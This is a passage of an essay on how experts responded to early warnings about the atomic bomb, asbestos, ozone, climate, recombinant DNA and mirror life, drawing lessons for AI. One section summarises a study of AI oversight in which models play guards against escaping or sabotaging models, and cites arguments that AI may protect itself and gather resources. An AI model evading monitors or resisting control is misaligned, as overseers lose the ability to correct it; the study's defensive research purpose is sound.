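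What scientists asked the government to do seems to have mattered more than who asked. Oliphant was a visitor who held no office in the United States, yet he helped bring about the Manhattan Project. Bush was much closer to power, but his hard lobbying of the secretary of war for international control also failed. Scientists succeeded when they offered a government at war a new weapon, or when they controlled what they wanted to restrict, as they did with their own papers, but they failed when they asked a government to give up an advantage. Some people therefore go too far when they conclude from these failures that expertise, prestige and access to leaders are not enough, and that only the person who makes decisions can reliably affect them.

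### Was there a race to win?

Most of the scientists who joined the project did so because they feared Germany would build the bomb first. In fact, Germany made little effort to build one. In 1942 its leaders decided against a full-scale programme, largely because they did not expect a bomb in time to affect the war, and German physicists never achieved a self-sustaining reaction.

Critics of the scientists therefore argue that their warnings helped to start a race with Germany, which had no serious bomb program. On this view, the warnings mainly brought nuclear weapons forward, perhaps by a decade. The project took about 220,000 person-years and, in 1944, some 0.4% of American GDP, which would have been very hard to justify in peacetime. A bomb built in the mid-1950s would have come after Stalin's death in 1953, when the prospects for international control might have been better. Einstein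 partly agreed with the critics, saying in 1947 that he would have done nothing if he had known that the Germans would fail.

If Wellerstein is right that the letter did little to produce the bomb, it also did little to start a race for it, and Einstein was too hard on himself. The criticism applies better to Frisch, Peierls and Oliphant. The figure of a decade is a guess, but some delay seems likely without the pressure of war.

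Ord thinks racing Germany to the bomb was reasonable on the evidence of the time. Germany had discovered fission and started an official programme early. It also had the industry, since it spent more on its V-2 rockets than the Americans spent on the bomb. As late as April 1942, a German experimental reactor showed a net gain of neutrons, three months before an American one did. Germany's main disadvantage was that the Nazis had driven so many of its scientists abroad. Frisch and Peierls had also given a reason to build the bomb without using it. They argued that no shelter would protect people from a German bomb, so the most effective reply was to threaten Germany with another.

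These views conflict less than they seem to, because a decision can be sensible when people make it and still turn out badly. The critics largely accept that the scientists had good reason to be afraid in 1939. The disagreement is more about what the scientists could have learned, and when. Ord finds it surprising that the British and Americans did so little spying on the German programme until after the Normandy landings of June 1944. The Americans had built most of their factories by the time they reached the German scientists, and a reviewer quoted in the Texas National Security Review's *Book Review Roundtable Nuclear Spies* argues that they could not be confident before then that there was no German bomb.

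Ignorance did other harm as well. In 1943 some of the leading American physicists feared that Germany might poison the Allies' food with radioactive material from a reactor, and they began working out how to do it themselves. They stopped when further analysis suggested that the Germans were unlikely to try. But better information could also have sped up weapons work. Ord thinks that if the Germans had known in 1942 how far the Americans had got, they would very likely have expanded their programme instead of cutting it back.

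Starting the bomb project is easier to defend than continuing it. In late 1944 Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist at Los Alamos, resigned after learning from a British colleague that Germany was not building a bomb. No other scientist left the project for that reason, even after Germany surrendered.

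## How far does the comparison between nuclear weapons and AI hold?

In November 2014 Stuart Russell used the history of the atomic bomb to argue that AI researchers were too relaxed. Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist, had just told the website Edge, in *The Myth Of AI* (2014), that the fear of machines taking over resembled a religion. He thought it distracted people from practical dangers, such as cheap killer drones, which would be as deadly in the hands of teenagers as under the control of an AI. Russell answered Lanier and the scientists who had commented on his talk in a short piece, *Of myths and moonshine* (2014). His argument runs roughly as follows:

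1. In September 1933 Rutherford, the leading authority on the atomic nucleus, dismissed the idea of getting power from it as moonshine.
2. The next day, Szilard thought of the neutron chain reaction.
3. So when an eminent expert says that a technology is impossible, or centuries away, this is weak evidence that people are safe from it.
4. Some experts were saying this about superintelligence. Russell had in mind the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who had suggested that it would take centuries.
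5. Nobody needs to prove that a catastrophe will happen before working to prevent it. A convincing argument that the chance is more than infinitesimal is enough.
6. There is such an argument for AI, because a machine that is very good at making decisions may have a badly specified goal, and will have reason to protect itself and gather resources in order to reach it.

The Rutherford story removes one excuse for ignoring the danger, but the reason to expect a danger comes from the argument about goals, which doesn't depend on that story. Russell supported the argument with a point about optimisation. If a machine controls n quantities but its goal depends on only k of them, it will often push the others to extreme values, because the goal doesn't penalise this. For example, a car told only to minimise travel time would drive as fast as it could, even if that harmed its passengers. The Future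 of Humanity Institute (FHI), which Bostrom directed at Oxford, reprinted this part of the reply as a description of its own position.

### How much does Rutherford's mistake prove?

Rutherford's speech prompted Szilard's idea, so the one-day gap between them is not evidence of how long a breakthrough usually takes to follow a dismissal. Physicists also needed nine more years to get a chain reaction running. But that is still a short time for something the world's leading expert had called moonshine, so Russell's point still holds.

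It is harder to say how much less people should trust such dismissals. Suppose that experts dismiss 95% of the technologies that will not arrive within 20 years, and 60% of those that will. Someone who gave a technology a 10% chance of arriving in that time should lower their estimate to about 6.6% after hearing that experts dismiss it. If experts dismissed only 5% of the technologies that do arrive, the estimate should fall to about 0.6%. Rutherford's mistake shows that experts sometimes dismiss technologies that arrive, but not how often. Finding that out would require counting the correct dismissals as well, and people rarely retell those.

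Many people who doubted predictions about new technologies turned out to be right. Physicists have worked on fusion reactors since the 1950s, and anyone who said then that fusion would not supply commercial electricity for decades was right. So were people who doubted I. J. Good's forecast of an ultraintelligent machine before 2000. Lanier gave the example of AI researchers who tried and failed for three decades to translate between languages with a compact set of rules and two dictionaries. In an interview for Aventine's podcast, Russell said that in earlier AI booms "expectations raced ahead of reality", and that people rushed to abandon the field when the machines disappointed them.

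The translation example also supports Russell's argument. In the 1990s researchers at IBM and elsewhere gave up on the rules and matched phrases against huge collections of human translations, which worked well enough to be useful. The sceptics had been right about the rule-based method, but they would have been wrong to conclude that machines could never translate. Rutherford made that kind of mistake when he judged what was possible by the methods of his time, though he was right about those methods.

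Experts who badly want a technology to work can also give up on it too soon. Ord describes how American and Soviet teams abandoned centrifuges during the war for separating uranium-235. Small teams later got them working using existing engineering techniques, and the centrifuges proved about 50 times as efficient as the alternatives.

None of this gives a probability or a date for superintelligence, and Russell needed at least a rough idea of both. In his slides *The Long-Term Future of (Artificial) Intelligence*, he used the Rutherford story to answer people who say "It'll never happen". He granted that few AI researchers thought superintelligence was imminent, but said the problem was worth addressing immediately if there was a "non-negligible possibility in the medium term". He also imagined a superior alien civilisation emailing humanity to say it would arrive in 30 to 50 years, and humanity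 replying with an out-of-office message. The joke depends on the aliens having given a date, which nobody has done for superintelligence. People who expect it in 300 years can reasonably make different plans from people who expect it in 30.

Russell's argument is a good reply to anyone who is sure that superintelligence is impossible, but the AI Impacts surveys suggest that fewer researchers think so now. Researchers disagree mainly about how dangerous such machines would be, and Rutherford's mistake is not evidence either way.

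### Alignment and fusion

Russell wanted researchers to continue AI research but treat alignment as an intrinsic part of it, "much as containment is an intrinsic part of modern nuclear fusion research". A fusion reactor joins light nuclei in a gas heated to more than 100 million degrees. In the most common designs, magnetic fields hold the gas away from the walls, and if they fail, the gas cools and the reaction stops. Fusion researchers don't need to be persuaded to work on containment, because a reactor can't run without it.

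Alignment is partly like this. Russell pointed out that even fairly unintelligent machines will need to be aligned if they work around people, and companies have a commercial reason to make products that follow instructions. But a badly aligned machine may keep working, and its owner may be pleased with it until it does something harmful. Commercial pressure will lead companies to fix the faults that customers notice, which may not include the most dangerous ones.

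A fission power station is a closer comparison. The Chernobyl plant generated electricity for years without containment buildings, the strong structures around reactors that hold in radioactive material. Regulators elsewhere required them because generating electricity gave operators too little reason to pay for them. If alignment is more like containment, researchers will not necessarily solve it in the ordinary course of making AI useful.

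### Which differences matter for early attention?

Ord studied the history of the atomic bomb to learn about technologies such as AI, but he warned readers not to assume that they would follow the same course. When he wrote in November 2022, the world was not on the brink of total war. The new technologies were not weapons, and he expected them to come more from companies and open academic projects than from competing national programmes. He hoped this would prevent another arms race.

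That hope now looks optimistic. Russell's slides already described "an industry arms race", in which small improvements are worth billions once a system is good enough to use. Four months after Ord's report, the Future of Life Institute complained in an open letter that AI companies were in an "out-of-control race" (quoted in The Guardian's *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence*, 2025).

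Other differences affected how easily experts could see the danger and start work on it:

| | Atomic bomb | AI | Easier to attend to early |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theory | Physicists could estimate a bomb's size and power before building one | No accepted theory predicts what a more powerful system will do | The bomb |
| Triggering discovery | Fission, announced in January 1939 | Many advances over decades | The bomb |
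| Openness | Secret from 1940 | Mostly published, though companies now publish less | AI |
| Purpose | A weapon | A general-purpose tool | The bomb |
| Visible success | One explosion settled whether it worked | People dispute what each achievement means | The bomb, but only at the end |

The most important difference is probably that physicists had a theory they could calculate from. They could measure how neutrons multiplied in a pile of uranium too small to sustain a reaction, then calculate how large a pile would have to be to sustain one. AI researchers can also experiment on weak systems, but they have no formula for the point at which a system could escape control. Frisch and Peierls's estimate was rough, but it was good enough to persuade a government to act, and nobody who warned about AI in the twentieth century could offer anything similar.

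The discovery of fission also gave physicists an obvious time to start, because they then knew what to measure. AI researchers have had no equivalent. The release of ChatGPT came closest, but it changed people's opinions about AI more than it changed theories about it.

Even physicists could miss the significance of a successful experiment. According to Ord, Werner Heisenberg, a leader of the German nuclear programme, realised only after the war that his team's reactor experiment of April 1942 was evidence that a self-sustaining reaction was within reach. The team could have used the result to ask for a much larger programme, but did not.

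The purpose of the technology matters because Szilard never had to convince anyone that an atomic bomb would hurt people. Those who warn about AI have to explain why a useful machine would do harm, and then persuade people that avoiding the harm is worth giving up some of the benefits. Most of these differences make it easier to excuse AI researchers for being slow to act, but the openness of their field does not. A worried mathematician in 1970 could read most of what AI researchers knew, while secrecy kept a physicist outside the Manhattan Project in 1943 from even finding out what there was to worry about.

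### Could a bomb set fire to the air?

The makers of the bomb did face one question that closely resembles the one about superintelligence, which was whether their own work might kill everyone. In the summer of 1942, Oppenheimer, Teller and others were studying whether a fission bomb could set off a much larger explosion by fusing light nuclei. Teller noticed that a bomb would be hotter than anything that had ever existed on Earth. He worried that it might fuse nitrogen nuclei in the air or hydrogen nuclei in the sea, and that the heat could spread the reaction around the world.

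Oppenheimer took the worry to Arthur Compton, his superior. Compton later recalled thinking that it would be better to accept "the slavery of the Nazis" than to run such a risk. After further calculations, the group soon concluded that a runaway reaction was impossible and had seemed possible only because Teller's assumptions were so cautious.

Teller and two colleagues set out the reasoning in a report of 1946, which may differ from the wartime version. They compared two quantities. One, G(T), is the energy that nuclear reactions release each second in air at temperature T. The other, L(T), is the energy that the hot air loses each second. The reaction can spread only if G(T) is greater than L(T), so the report calculated a safety factor:

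safety factor = L(T) / G(T)

A fire in the air would die out at any temperature where the ratio of energy lost to energy produced is above 1. Nobody had measured how readily two nitrogen nuclei react, so the physicists assumed that the nuclei react whenever they touch, and that each reaction releases as much energy as the most dangerous plausible case. For the energy lost, they counted the radiation that electrons give off when nuclei deflect them, which escapes because air is transparent to it.

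Even on these assumptions, more energy would be lost than gained. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes the conclusion that "no self-propagating chain of nuclear reactions is likely to be started". The physicists were uneasy that the safety factor shrank at very high temperatures, but only bombs far larger than those they were considering could produce such heat. They also found that radiation leaving a large enough fireball would take extra energy from the electrons, increasing the losses.

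The calculation dealt well with the reaction people feared, because the physicists made assumptions that overstated the danger wherever they lacked knowledge. But it could not rule out something they had not thought of. In their report, they acknowledged a "distant possibility" that the air might burn in some less simple way, and asked for more work because the experimental evidence was thin. Time reported that Hans Bethe, who had worked on the bomb, told a Senate committee after the war only that ignition seemed "extremely unlikely". In 1979 Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood, physicists at the Livermore weapons laboratory, concluded that neither the air nor the oceans could sustain such a reaction under any circumstances.

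Ord is more impressed by the physicists' decision to make the wartime check than by the check itself. Secrecy prevented outside review, and the physicists had a strong reason to want the answer they got. He also points to the Castle Bravo test of 1954, in which American physicists expected a bomb to yield 5 megatons. They had assumed that one form of lithium in the fuel would contribute nothing, but it contributed more than the other form, and the bomb was three times as powerful as they had predicted.

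The chance of a mistake like this can matter more than the calculated risk. Suppose a calculation gives a 3 in a million chance of disaster, but there is a 1% chance that the calculation is badly wrong, in which case the chance of disaster is 1 in 1,000. That possibility adds 10 in a million, for a total of about 13 in a million. Castle Bravo is an imperfect comparison, because its designers wanted an accurate figure, while the 1946 report assumed the worst about nitrogen. But the designers went wrong by leaving out a reaction, and pessimistic assumptions about the reactions that are included do not make up for one that is missing. Ord suggests that a second team should have analysed the problem independently, and another should have looked for the strongest arguments against going ahead.

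### The Compton constant

In May 2025 Max Tegmark asked AI companies to do a similar calculation before they built a superintelligence. He told The Guardian that they had to calculate the percentage chance of losing control of it, and that saying "we feel good about it" was not enough. He thought that agreement on a figure among several companies would create the political will for international safety rules. Tegmark and his students call this probability the *Compton constant* in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek et al., 2025).

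Nobody seems sure what probability Compton used. The figure comes from a magazine article that the novelist Pearl Buck published in 1959, fourteen years after the first nuclear test. According to Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*, Compton would let the project proceed only if the chance of disaster was below three in a million. The Guardian says he calculated odds of slightly less than one in three million. Engels and colleagues give less than three in 100,000, and call the story apocryphal. The largest of these figures is 90 times the smallest. The 1946 report gives a safety factor, not a probability.

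Engels and colleagues tried to make a start on estimating the probability for AI. They studied a proposal in which people use a weak AI system that they trust to check a somewhat stronger one, then use the stronger one to check the next, and so on. Control fails if any check fails, so the chance of success is the product of the chances at each step. To estimate these, the researchers had language models play games in which a "Guard" tries to stop a "Houdini" from getting away with something. They rated the players on the Elo scale used in chess:

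chance that the Guard wins = 1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

Here G and H are the ratings of the Guard and the Houdini at that game. A Guard rated 400 points below its opponent wins one game in 11. The researchers also measured how each rating rose with a model's general ability, which let them choose the best number of steps for overseeing a much more capable system.

"Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight" estimates how often a weaker AI, called the Guard, would successfully oversee an AI 400 points above it in general ability. The estimated success rate was 51.7% when the Guard judged a debate, 13.5% in the party game Mafia, 10% when the Guard looked for sabotage hidden in computer code, and 9.4% in a simulated escape from an AI company. Even the debate result is poor, because a judge who guessed at random would be right half the time.

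Tegmark told The Guardian that he had found a 90% probability that a highly advanced AI would pose an existential threat. That figure is close to the failure rates in the two hardest games, but those games cannot support his claim. In the simulated escape, one language model pretended to break out, another pretended to stop it, and a third decided what happened. Engels and colleagues acknowledge that role-playing an escape is very different from escaping.

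They also point out that a small risk grows if people keep taking it. If each attempt at oversight has a probability p of permanent failure, and people make an attempt every τ years, control has an even chance of lasting for

t = τ × ln(½) / ln(1 − p)

If p is 10% and there is one attempt a year, that is about six and a half years. The calculation is correct if p stays constant and the attempts are independent, but it requires a value for p.

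The main objection to Tegmark's proposal is that no accepted theory gives a way to calculate the probability of losing control of a superintelligence. Teller and his colleagues knew which forces were involved and could put a limit on every term in their calculation. American regulators can ask nuclear power stations to keep the chance of core damage below 1 in 10,000 a year because engineers know how often pumps and valves fail. Nobody has comparable knowledge of how a superintelligence would fail. Engels and colleagues acknowledge that experts disagree about the probability, citing Yann LeCun, who considers it negligible, and Geoffrey Hinton, who considers it so high that loss of control is the default outcome. If companies had to publish a figure, each could choose a method that produced a convenient result, and several could agree on a number because they had made the same mistake.

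Tegmark's demand is still useful if companies take it as a request for an argument. The most valuable thing in the 1946 report was a list of assumptions that other physicists could challenge. An AI company could likewise publish its reasons for expecting to keep control, and say which it is least sure about, without pretending to know the probability of losing it.

### Were the scientists a restraint?

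Many people who compare AI with the bomb also want today's researchers to imitate the physicists. Posner, in *Are AI Scientists Reliving The Past?*, describes scientists who knew better than anyone how dangerous the bomb would be, but felt unable to limit it. He thinks AI researchers, who are now raising alarms about their own work, are in the same position. The comparison understates the power that physicists had in 1940, when they controlled what their own journals published, and the power that some AI researchers have now. Amodei, for example, runs one of the companies that he wants to slow down.

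In *Strange stability*, the Harvard historian Benjamin Wilson (2025) disputes the heroic picture of the scientists who advised the American government during the Cold War. He studies an elite group of advisers who promoted *strategic stability*, the idea that neither superpower would attack if each was sure that the other could strike back. In an interview for Harvard Gazette's *Cold War arms-control pioneers perhaps weren’t peacemakers we thought they were* (2025), he said that these advisers "wore a progressive face" but protected existing arrangements and ruled out more radical change, including disarmament. They called for constant weapons research, and the Pentagon or weapons companies paid many of them. According to Wilson's publisher, some opposed new missiles in public while supporting lavish funding for them in private.

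*Strange Stability: Learning from Scientific Myths of the Nuclear Age*, an August 2026 essay by the technology researcher Nathan Matias, retells one of Wilson's examples. Bethe and the physicist Richard Garwin wrote an article on missile defence for *Scientific American* in 1968. Their draft supported missile defence, but the magazine's editors steered them into opposing it. Later activists saw the two men as models of the independent scientist, without knowing that both had contracts with weapons makers at the time.

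Wilson's criticism applies mainly to the advisers of the 1950s and after. It does not show that Szilard was insincere in 1939 or that the Franck report was insincere in 1945. A defender of the later advisers could also point to the 1972 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defences, much as Bethe and Garwin had come to recommend. Ord is far more sympathetic to the scientists than Wilson is, and credits them with foresight and some notable successes, including the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, a journal that still warns the public about nuclear war. But he concludes that their efforts did not obviously have good effects overall, partly because Soviet spies obtained so much of their technical work.

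Matias thinks AI has the same problem. He suggests that companies can define "safety" and "alignment" to suit themselves, as the Cold War advisers did with "stability", and that some well-funded people who predict catastrophe may be seeking influence and secure jobs. He admits that he has a financial interest too, because he wants governments and universities to pay for independent testing of AI. His suspicion applies better to people who build AI while warning about it than to Turing or Wiener, who had no AI company to promote.

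A financial interest is a reason to check what a scientist says, but it does not make the scientist wrong. Bethe was taking money from weapons makers when he argued that an attacker could defeat missile defences with decoys, but other physicists could test that argument without knowing who paid him. Outsiders often cannot test a claim about an unreleased AI model, because the company making the claim also decides who may examine the model.

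## When has expert attention reached the risks of other new technologies?

Lessons for AI drawn from the atomic bomb rest on one technology, developed in one war. Specialists took up some early warnings about other technologies within months and others only after decades, and effective rules sometimes followed much later.

### A century of asbestos

In 1879, Canadian miners began digging up asbestos, a fibrous mineral that does not burn. In 1898 Lucy Deane, one of Britain's first women factory inspectors, reported that the dust was injuring workers' lungs and that its particles looked sharp and jagged under a microscope, like glass. Her account appeared in an annual report that politicians and officials received, and two more women inspectors made similar observations in 1909 and 1910. According to Gee and Greenberg, in *Asbestos*, officials ignored the inspectors even though nobody had refuted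 them.

In 1899 a London doctor, Montague Murray, saw a 33-year-old asbestos worker who said he was the only survivor of the ten people in his workroom. Murray told a government inquiry about him in 1906, but added that he had heard factories were now doing more to control dust. The inquiry left asbestos off its list of causes of industrial disease, and nobody checked whether the other nine workers had died, although checking would have needed no new science. By 1918 insurers in the United States and Canada had seen enough evidence of harm to refuse cover to asbestos workers.

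British doctors began to publish cases of asbestosis, a scarring of the lungs, in 1924, and the government eventually asked a medical inspector, E. R. A. Merewether, and a factory inspector, C. W. Price, to investigate. They examined 363 asbestos workers and reported in 1930 that 66% of those with at least 20 years in the job had the disease, compared with none of those with less than four years. The 66% figure was probably too low, because they examined only people who were still well enough to work. Dust regulations followed in 1931, but they covered only parts of the manufacturing process, and the authorities had brought only two prosecutions under them by 1968.

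Researchers took longer to identify the cancers. In 1953 the manufacturer Turner Brothers asked the epidemiologist Richard Doll to study its workers, and he found that those with 20 years' exposure had ten times the normal risk of lung cancer. The directors tried to suppress the result, but he published it in 1955. In 1960, researchers in South Africa linked asbestos to mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the chest or abdomen. They traced earlier exposure in 45 of 47 cases, including some people who had played on waste dumps as children. Britain adopted a complete ban in 1998, a hundred years after Deane's report.

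Gee and Greenberg attribute part of the delay to what they call the "latency lacuna". Asbestos diseases appear 10 to 40 years after exposure. By the time researchers had evidence of harm, factories had usually reduced the dust, so companies could say that the evidence reflected past conditions. Testing that claim would take another 20 to 40 years, after which companies could repeat it. Montague Murray had given a similar reassurance in 1906. A different Murray (1990) still defended properly controlled uses of the mineral in *Asbestos*, a chronology for the British Journal of Industrial Medicine.

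A Dutch study that Gee and Greenberg cite estimated that the Netherlands would have had 34,000 fewer asbestos victims, out of an expected 52,600, if it had banned asbestos in 1965 instead of 1993. Most experts already accepted by 1965 that asbestos caused mesothelioma, so ignorance explains little of the delay after that.

### Ozone and the climate

The warning about ozone came from people who could explain the danger in two lines of chemistry. In June 1974 Mario Molina and F. Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, Irvine, published a paper in *Nature* on chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases then used in spray cans and refrigerators. CFCs hardly react with anything near the ground, which made them safe to use but also allowed them to drift up to the stratosphere. Molina and Rowland argued that ultraviolet light there would break them apart and release chlorine, which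 destroys ozone:

Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The reaction frees the chlorine atom again, so a single atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules. Ozone shields living things from ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer. A year earlier, James Lovelock, who had detected CFCs in the air across the Atlantic, had written in the same journal that they posed no conceivable hazard.

Other chemists could test the argument at once, by measuring the reactions in a laboratory and sampling the stratosphere from balloons. The US National Academy of Sciences endorsed its main conclusion in 1976, and the United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978. Progress then stalled, partly because revised calculations predicted smaller ozone losses. In May 1985 British scientists reported that springtime ozone over their Antarctic station had fallen by about 40%, which nobody had predicted.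 Governments signed the Montreal Protocol, a treaty to cut CFC production, in September 1987, before scientists had settled what caused the Antarctic hole. DuPont, the largest producer, had long resisted regulation, but it announced its support for international limits in 1986, when it could hope to sell substitutes.

The greenhouse effect has a much longer history, but the scientists who first studied it were not alarmed. In 1896 the Swedish chemist Svante Arrhenius calculated that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would warm the Earth by five or six degrees Celsius. He looked forward to the milder weather, so his work was a prediction rather than an early warning. Edward Teller's 1959 speech to American oil executives is a better example of a warning. Teller, who had once worried that an atomic bomb would ignite the air, told them that carbon dioxide from fuel could melt the ice caps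 and put New York under water. In 1965 scientific advisers warned President Lyndon Johnson that the changes in climate could be harmful.

Scientists were already doing sustained work on global warming by 1979, when a panel led by the meteorologist Jule Charney estimated that doubling atmospheric carbon dioxide would cause about 3°C of warming, give or take 1.5°C. Governments signed a general climate treaty in 1992 but did not agree on binding cuts for rich countries until 1997. By the 1990s specialists had largely accepted the warning, so neglect by specialists cannot explain why emissions kept rising. Fossil fuels were harder to replace than CFCs because they supplied most of the world's energy, while CFCs were made by a few dozen companies that could sell other chemicals instead.

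### Biologists who warned about their own work

In the early 1970s biologists learned to cut DNA from one organism, join it to DNA from another and put the result into bacteria, which copied it. Paul Berg of Stanford planned to do this with DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents. In 1971 another biologist, Robert Pollack, pointed out that the bacteria Berg meant to use live in the human gut, and Berg put off the experiment.

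The concern became public in September 1973, when Maxine Singer and Dieter Söll published a letter in *Science* on behalf of a conference they had chaired. In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues asked biologists everywhere to postpone experiments that would give bacteria new toxins, new resistance to antibiotics, or DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause tumours. As far as anyone knows, biologists complied. In February 1975 about 140 people met at Asilomar, the California conference centre where AI researchers also met in 2009. They agreed that the research should continue under strict guidelines. The Congressional Research Service's *Mirror Life* (2025) notes that these influenced the guidelines of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). The NIH issued its rules in 1976 and could enforce them by withdrawing grants.

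Few warnings have led to action faster, though the danger may have been small. The feared outbreaks did not happen, and the NIH began relaxing its rules within a few years. Most biologists came to think that the ordinary experiments had been safe all along, but the rules may still have prevented an accident. The people at Asilomar spent little time discussing deliberate misuse, and they did not ask the public whether it wanted the research.

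Biologists followed a similar course half a century later with mirror life. Many molecules exist in two forms that mirror each other like left and right hands. Living things build proteins almost entirely from left-handed amino acids and put right-handed sugars in their DNA. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite form of each. Immune systems recognise microbes largely by the shape of their molecules, so a mirror bacterium might infect people, animals and plants without triggering much of an immune response.

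In December 2024 a group of 38 scientists warned in *Science* against creating mirror organisms and published a 299-page technical report. They thought anyone who tried would need at least another decade and a lot of money. The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* reports that several of them had hoped to make a mirror organism themselves, but changed their minds when they analysed the risks. The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* reports that the scientists do not believe anyone is now trying to make one.

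The response has been quick. Some of the scientists set up the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, which asked the National Academies in Washington to hold the workshop recorded in their *Mirror Image Biology* (2026). Meetings also took place in Paris and Manchester in 2025 and in Singapore in September 2026. According to ECOticias, a UNESCO committee recommended a worldwide moratorium, and two American funders, the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation and Renaissance Philanthropy, said they would not fund work aimed at creating mirror organisms. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) proposed starting with a code of conduct and voluntary promises by scientists and funders, which could prepare the way for government action.

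*Mirror life is a very, very bad idea* (Ireland, 2026) quotes the synthetic biologist John Glass as saying that "pretty much everyone agrees" that creating mirror life would be a mistake. Biologists agree less about what to restrict in the meantime. Mirror-image molecules could make long-lasting drugs because the body does not easily break them down, but some of the same techniques would help someone build a mirror cell. The chemist Ting Zhu discussed whether to stop such research in a 2025 *Nature* article listed in *Mirror Life* (2025). The danger is also uncertain. British government advisers noted that reversed molecules might make it harder for a bacterium to infect ordinary cells, according to the Russian-language news article *Опасность зеркальной жизни* (kz24.news).

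The table gives the lags for all five technologies, counted from the first public warning.

| Technology | First public warning | Sustained expert attention | Action | What moved people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asbestos | 1898, a factory inspector | About 1930 (32 years) | Dust rules 1931 (33 years); British ban 1998 (100 years) | Doctors' case reports, a survey of workers, later the press and trade unions |
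| CFCs and ozone | 1974, two chemists | 1974–76 (within 2 years) | US spray-can ban 1978 (4 years); Montreal Protocol 1987 (13 years) | Chemistry that others could test, then the Antarctic hole |
| Climate change | 1959, a physicist | By 1979 (20 years) | General treaty 1992 (33 years); binding cuts agreed 1997 (38 years) | Measurements of carbon dioxide and temperature, and computer models |
| Recombinant DNA | 1973, biologists in the field | 1974 (1 year) | Voluntary pause 1974 (1 year); NIH rules 1976 (3 years) | Researchers who controlled the experiments |
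| Mirror life | 2024, biologists in the field | 2024 (at once) | Refusals to fund from 2025; no binding international rules by October 2026 | The researchers' own analysis |

Several of these dates are debatable. In 2010, *Wired* said in a headline that mirror-image cells might kill everyone. If that counts as the first warning about mirror life, specialists took 14 years to respond rather than days. Specialists will always seem to have responded quickly if the first warning is taken to be one by other specialists, because that leaves out earlier warnings by journalists and novelists.

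### The machines that never came

Self-replicating nanotechnology attracted a similar warning, but the alarm faded. In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the engineer K. Eric Drexler described machines the size of large molecules that could assemble almost anything atom by atom, including copies of themselves. If each machine took 1,000 seconds to copy itself, a single machine would become about 69 billion in ten hours. Drexler calculated that the machines would outweigh the Earth within two days if they did not run out of raw materials. People called the result "grey goo".

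The idea spread slowly until Bill Joy brought it to a large audience in 2000. Prominent chemists then discussed it, mainly to reject it. Richard Smalley, who had won a Nobel Prize for discovering a new form of carbon, argued in 2001 that no machine could pick up single atoms and put them in chosen positions, because its fingers would be too fat and too sticky. In 2004 Britain's Royal Society and Royal Academy of Engineering found no sign that self-replicating machines were on the way, and recommended research on a more immediate danger, the toxicity of very small manufactured particles. Drexler himself argued that year that a molecular factory would not need free-roaming replicators and would be easier to build without them.

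None of this proved that grey goo was impossible. Specialists lost interest because nobody knew how to build the machines or was close to doing so. Forty years after Drexler's book, their loss of interest seems to have done no harm. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013) listed nanotechnology, along with mobile phones, among technologies that were poorly understood but "already widespread". That description applies to nanoparticles, not to self-replicating machines.

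### What the European Environment Agency counted

The European Environment Agency has made the best-known attempt to learn from many warnings at once. Its first volume, published in 2001, contained 14 case studies of dangers to health and the environment, including asbestos. The second followed in 2013 and added leaded petrol, mercury poisoning, tobacco smoke and others. For that volume, the editors and an advisory board chose the subjects and invited experts who had already studied them, often at first hand. They all answered the same questions, and other experts reviewed the chapters. edie's *Precautionary principle important for decision-makers, new research shows* reports that the agency asked contributors to the first volume to judge decisions by the "spirit of the times", without hindsight.

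In most of the cases, which the agency calls false negatives, people gave a warning, nobody acted on it, and harm followed. American experts warned about lead in petrol in 1925, when an equally effective alcohol additive was available, but countries began to phase lead out only in the 1970s. In Minamata, Japan, a chemical company poisoned people with mercury through the fish they ate. Doctors there at first missed the harm to unborn children because the profession believed this kind of mercury could not cross the placenta. The agency blames such delays on the novelty of the problems, badly evaluated information, opposition from companies and established scientists, and institutions that favour the short term.

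These histories are good evidence of how delays happen, but they are not much help in estimating how often a warning deserves attention, because the editors mostly chose subjects where something had gone wrong. The agency recognised this weakness and invited industry to suggest false positives (dangers that governments acted on but that later proved unreal) for the first volume. It found none it considered suitable.

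For the second volume, Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, searched the literature and interviewed experts, and found 88 cases that somebody had described as false positives. They accepted a case only if regulators had taken action and scientists had later become confident that the danger did not exist, with a probability of at least 67%. About a third of the 88 turned out to be real dangers, such as acid rain. In another third the evidence was unsettled. Most of the rest were alarms that no regulator had acted on, or cases where critics had considered only some of the risks. Just four met the definition:

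- American rules requiring warning labels on the sweetener saccharin
- official reluctance to allow irradiated food
- a decision to plant extra maize in 1971 in case a crop disease returned
- the American vaccination campaign against swine flu in 1976

In the swine flu campaign of 1976, experts moved fast and were wrong. That January, a new strain of flu infected twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey and killed one of them. It resembled the strain behind the pandemic of 1918–19, and three popular theories about the timing of epidemics suggested that another was due. By March, government advisers were recommending mass vaccination. About 40 million people received the vaccine, and between one in 100,000 and one in 200,000 of them developed Guillain–Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder that can cause paralysis. That is 200 to 400 cases, when the rate among unvaccinated people would have produced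 fewer than 40. The epidemic never came, but Hansen and Tickner think the decision was defensible given what scientists knew.

Hansen and Tickner conclude that false positives are "few and far between" compared with false negatives, and that fear of them is misplaced. Their count cannot support this, because they started from complaints about excessive regulation, a large share of which came from a few books by critics, and found that 4 of 88 held up. To learn how often precaution is mistaken, they would have had to start from a list of precautions. The count also depends on the third of cases, about 29, that remain unsettled. If all of these proved harmless and regulators had acted in each, the number of false positives would rise from 4 to 33, or 38% of the list. They accept that other researchers might have sorted the cases differently.

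A hostile commentary published by Cambridge Network objects that their definition of a false alarm requires preventive action. The clearest example of what this excludes is the scare over the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine. Many British parents refused the vaccine because of a supposed link with autism, but no government withdrew it. This is a serious omission for anyone asking whether false alarms do harm.

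### Three explanations for the timing

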